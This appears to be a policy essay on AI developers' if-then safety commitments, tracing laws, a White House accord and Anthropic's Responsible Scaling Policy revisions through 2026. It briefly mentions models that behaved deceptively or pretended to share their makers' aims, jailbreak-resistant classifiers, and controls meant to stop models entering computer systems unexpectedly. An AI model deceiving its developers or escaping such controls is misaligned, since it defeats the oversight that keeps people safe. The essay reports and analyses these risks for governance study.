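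Another critic argued that people writing if-then commitments in 2020 might well have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The critic concluded that companies should act as though they had made those promises and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed. On this view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if it is unclear whether it has met a condition.

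The argument's weakness is that the promises are hypothetical. People in 2020 might have chosen conditions that turned out to be poor signs of danger, and a sensible policy would have revised them. But the worry behind the argument is reasonable, and real cases support it. xAI dropped thresholds that one of its models had already passed. Karnofsky himself left self-replication, the trigger in his 2023 sketch, off his 2024 list. If a company can revise its conditions as models approach them, the conditions don't constrain it much.

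### Do voluntary promises mature?

Karnofsky answers such criticism by arguing that standards mature through voluntary practice. The grading study partly supports this. Even a company that adopted its peers' best practices would have scored just 39 percent on risk analysis. Nobody may yet know how to set a good numerical limit for the risk from an AI model, so time and experiment could help. On governance, such a company would have scored 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent, and Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe a dedicated risk executive in any detail. The field's youth is a poor excuse for that gap, because banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company needs no new science to appoint them.

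### What law has added

Lawmakers took up the idea of safety frameworks about a year sooner than Karnofsky had suggested they might, when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. But so far, they have mostly required companies to publish a framework and follow it, without requiring specific protections for specific capabilities.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, secures its model weights, and uses outside assessors. The developer still chooses its own thresholds and the corresponding protections. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

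Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its own published rule now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. The law also gives companies a reason to write rules that are hard to break. If a framework says only that a company "may" pause development, continuing wouldn't easily violate it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law, which the researchers judged less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky had hoped for a common minimum standard, but SB 53 lets each company set its own.

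New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't prescribe which protections they must adopt for a given capability.

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must first reduce them to an acceptable level.

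Of these laws, the Code comes closest to an if-then commitment, because it bars a company from simply carrying on. It also requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, so the company always has a next threshold to consider, which partly answers the complaint about forgotten conditions. But the company still defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

Federal arrangements in the United States have remained voluntary. In August 2026, leading companies agreed to let the government review their most advanced models, but the government kept the terms private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders can't tell whether the terms include any thresholds.

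On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). The accord covers internal controls, monitoring, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, though later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.

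The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, among other things.

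None of these steps depends on what a model can do, so the accord is not an if-then commitment, and it doesn't require companies to publish or follow a framework. It could still fill a gap in the frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, only G42 and Anthropic had promised regular outside reviews of whether they were following their own policies, and Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had said little more than that they might involve outside experts. How much the new auditors add will depend on what the companies ask them to check. The companies are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards are in place, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

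## What happened when models neared the thresholds, and how Karnofsky changed course

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong enough case that its models were unlikely to help someone produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had helped design policies in which a model would at some point cross a recognisable line, but he now thought it had been a mistake to imagine that a single line could come both early enough to stop companies from imposing significant risk and late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

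### Stuck between low and high risk

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it called this problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high.

Anthropic therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which participants do physical laboratory work. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no figures and described the results only as ambiguous. Karnofsky mentioned a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, presumably the same one, whose results had not yet been published. Even a clear result would have been of limited use, because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

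Anthropic was unsure whether its model was dangerous, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, much as Karnofsky had recommended in December 2024. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

Anthropic had also been loosening parts of the policy as its models improved. In October 2024, a month after the Carnegie paper appeared, it dropped the sixfold buffer, Karnofsky's most detailed example, because the science of testing could not support such a precise margin. It also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. The promise had been one of the stronger answers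 to doubts that the 2023 policy would ever force a wait.

Then, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was a jailbreak that gave many people access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that danger. This is plausible for the weapons threat. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month that it activated the safeguards, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

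### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Karnofsky thinks the policy achieved the most on jailbreaks. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. Installing them took cooperation from across the company. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that without something very similar to the policy, only some teams would have cared about this work, and the protection would have been weak.

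Publishing a report on the safeguards helped too. When staff proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on this one set of topics deserved so much of the company's effort.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model's weights. But employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits. He also worries that the focus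 on weights drew effort away from routine security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Karnofsky is an insider defending a policy change he led, and no one can observe what Anthropic would have done without the old policy. Still, he admits that parts of the effort may have been a poor use of resources, which makes his more favourable claims about jailbreaks easier to believe.

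### How a requirement nobody can meet causes harm

Karnofsky's main argument for rewriting the policy concerned the levels above ASL-3. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The old policy left those levels largely undefined, but people understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research.
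2. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years.
3. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.
4. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. Some rivals were not far behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity. With the evidence still ambiguous, most people would think Anthropic was crying wolf.
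5. Staff therefore had no sensible plan to follow. They could attempt long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.
6. Anyone assessing a model knew that a finding that it had crossed the line could badly damage the company, with little benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capability, or that protections were on track.

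Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. But the sixth step applies to any rule with a painful consequence, not only to unachievable requirements, because the consequence gives the people who apply the rule a reason to conclude that it doesn't apply yet. A company can remove that pressure by removing the consequence, or it can give the decision to someone with less to lose. Anthropic mostly did the first and took some steps towards the second.

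### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even leading states could steal the weights and cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, and use AI to search those records for signs of trouble. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

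The policy also requires two new kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, such as making Anthropic's own search for jailbreaks more effective than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic grades its progress but does not promise to stop if it falls short. Karnofsky compares this with running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

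Anthropic must produce a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how much danger remains after safeguards and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve. Outside review is required if the Trust requests it. It is also required if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements.

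Anthropic thus dropped its general promise to delay development or deployment until its own models were acceptably safe. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps two narrower promises to delay, both for models past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

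These are if-then commitments, but they apply only when waiting has little downside or when every rival is careful. They don't cover the case that worried people most in 2023, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

### How far Karnofsky moved

The table compares Karnofsky's two papers from late 2024 with his explanation of the new policy.

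| Question | 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a developer promise to delay if protections aren't ready? | Yes, with an escape clause | No, although a delay might sometimes be right | Large |
| How should it choose its protections? | By asking what would keep the risk low | By asking what is ambitious but achievable | Large |
| What follows if a model does well on the hardest tests? | Developers should assume it may well be dangerous | They may add safeguards, but will struggle to convince others | Some |
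| How much does security for model weights matter? | It is one of two conditions in his main example | It is extremely important, but perhaps not the best use of security effort | Some |
| Should careful companies stop while others continue? | Not necessarily | Not as a rule | Little |
| Can voluntary promises keep risk low? | No, regulation is needed | No, regulation is needed | None |
| Are the commitments permanent? | No, they are experiments | No, they are works in progress | None |

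Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment included the promise to delay. Without that promise, outsiders can learn from a company's capability threshold what the company will work on, but not what it will refrain from doing.

In 2023 Karnofsky already believed that companies could not protect their weights from the strongest states if powerful AI came very soon. He promoted the requirement anyway, reasoning that it was useful to agree on what was desirable and that companies could "figure something out" later. He writes that he had not expected people to treat the promises as hard unilateral commitments that were very difficult to revise.

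### The critics and Karnofsky's replies

Fortune (2026) judged that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules, which is clearly true. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic alone stopped training.

Other criticism concerned trust. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He wants people to judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without a strong presumption against loosening. He also denies that the company can change its promises at will, pointing out that this revision took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025.

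This answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of unreliability. Someone who worked for Anthropic or defended it because of the old promise has lost something even if the new policy is better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is similarly wary of relying on the company's good intentions. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

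Some people who read drafts of the policy asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old promise until it had to invoke the escape clause, which might at least have caused public alarm. Karnofsky expected no alarm. He thought other developers would learn that they could scrap such promises when inconvenient. In the meantime, staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans.

Others thought a pause could itself be a credible warning. Karnofsky accepts that this may one day be true, and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for a pause. He may publish a version of it. Until he does, the document can't serve the purposes he originally had in mind for these policies, because outsiders can't prepare for those circumstances or notice when they arrive.

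Someone also asked him whether lawmakers would now dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk. He replied that no leading company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy, and that lawmakers were better off knowing it. One commenter had expected the weaker promises and was more upset that Karnofsky, in their view, was shirking responsibility on government regulation. Karnofsky had written that he was sad and disappointed at how little interest there was in sufficient regulation, but he took the political climate as given when deciding what Anthropic should do. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic also tries to influence that climate.

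### Anthropic meets its AI research threshold

The new policy faced its first major test in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

A model can meet this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic relied on the alternative test, which is whether it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

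Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they leave the consequences unclear. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it or a report covers a model past the threshold, and on a literal reading no such model yet existed. The promise to delay while in the lead probably didn't apply either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

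On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This was presumably the part on AI research, which calls for better security, monitoring and testing. It is only part of an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense, because Anthropic had named the capability and the measures in advance but had not promised to wait until the measures were ready.

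The episode gives some support to his claim that companies assess themselves more honestly when the consequences are milder. Under the old policy, the same finding could have forced a pause just before the share sale. But Anthropic's record from earlier in the year is less reassuring. It revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July, to match what it said it had always meant. In August it reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Outside review made the disagreement public, but readers still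 can't check the forecasts behind the November finding.

### Slowing down without a tripwire

Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share-sale documents that the company would not slow down alone (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own to a limited extent.

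Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident prompted the delay, which Anthropic would extend if necessary. Karnofsky's example would require this kind of action, but Anthropic decided on it at the time, without having promised to take it if a model reached a particular capability.

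Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This pause is a precaution rather than an if-then commitment, because its stated aim gives outsiders no test for when releases should resume, and the July policy does not require such a pause at any capability threshold except in the two cases that depend on competitors.

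Anthropic's third step does have a rule that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The trigger and scope are reasonably clear, and the company announced them in advance. But the wait ends after 14 days whether or not any protection is ready, so the rule lacks the central feature of Karnofsky's proposal.

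The essay in which Amodei announced these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators working inside companies. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced models, with speed limits to keep AI from building ever better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Such a law could contain real if-then commitments, with the government deciding whether a company had met the conditions, but only if lawmakers specified the capabilities and the safeguards. Amodei still opposes a general pause, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that depends entirely on the company's own judgment.
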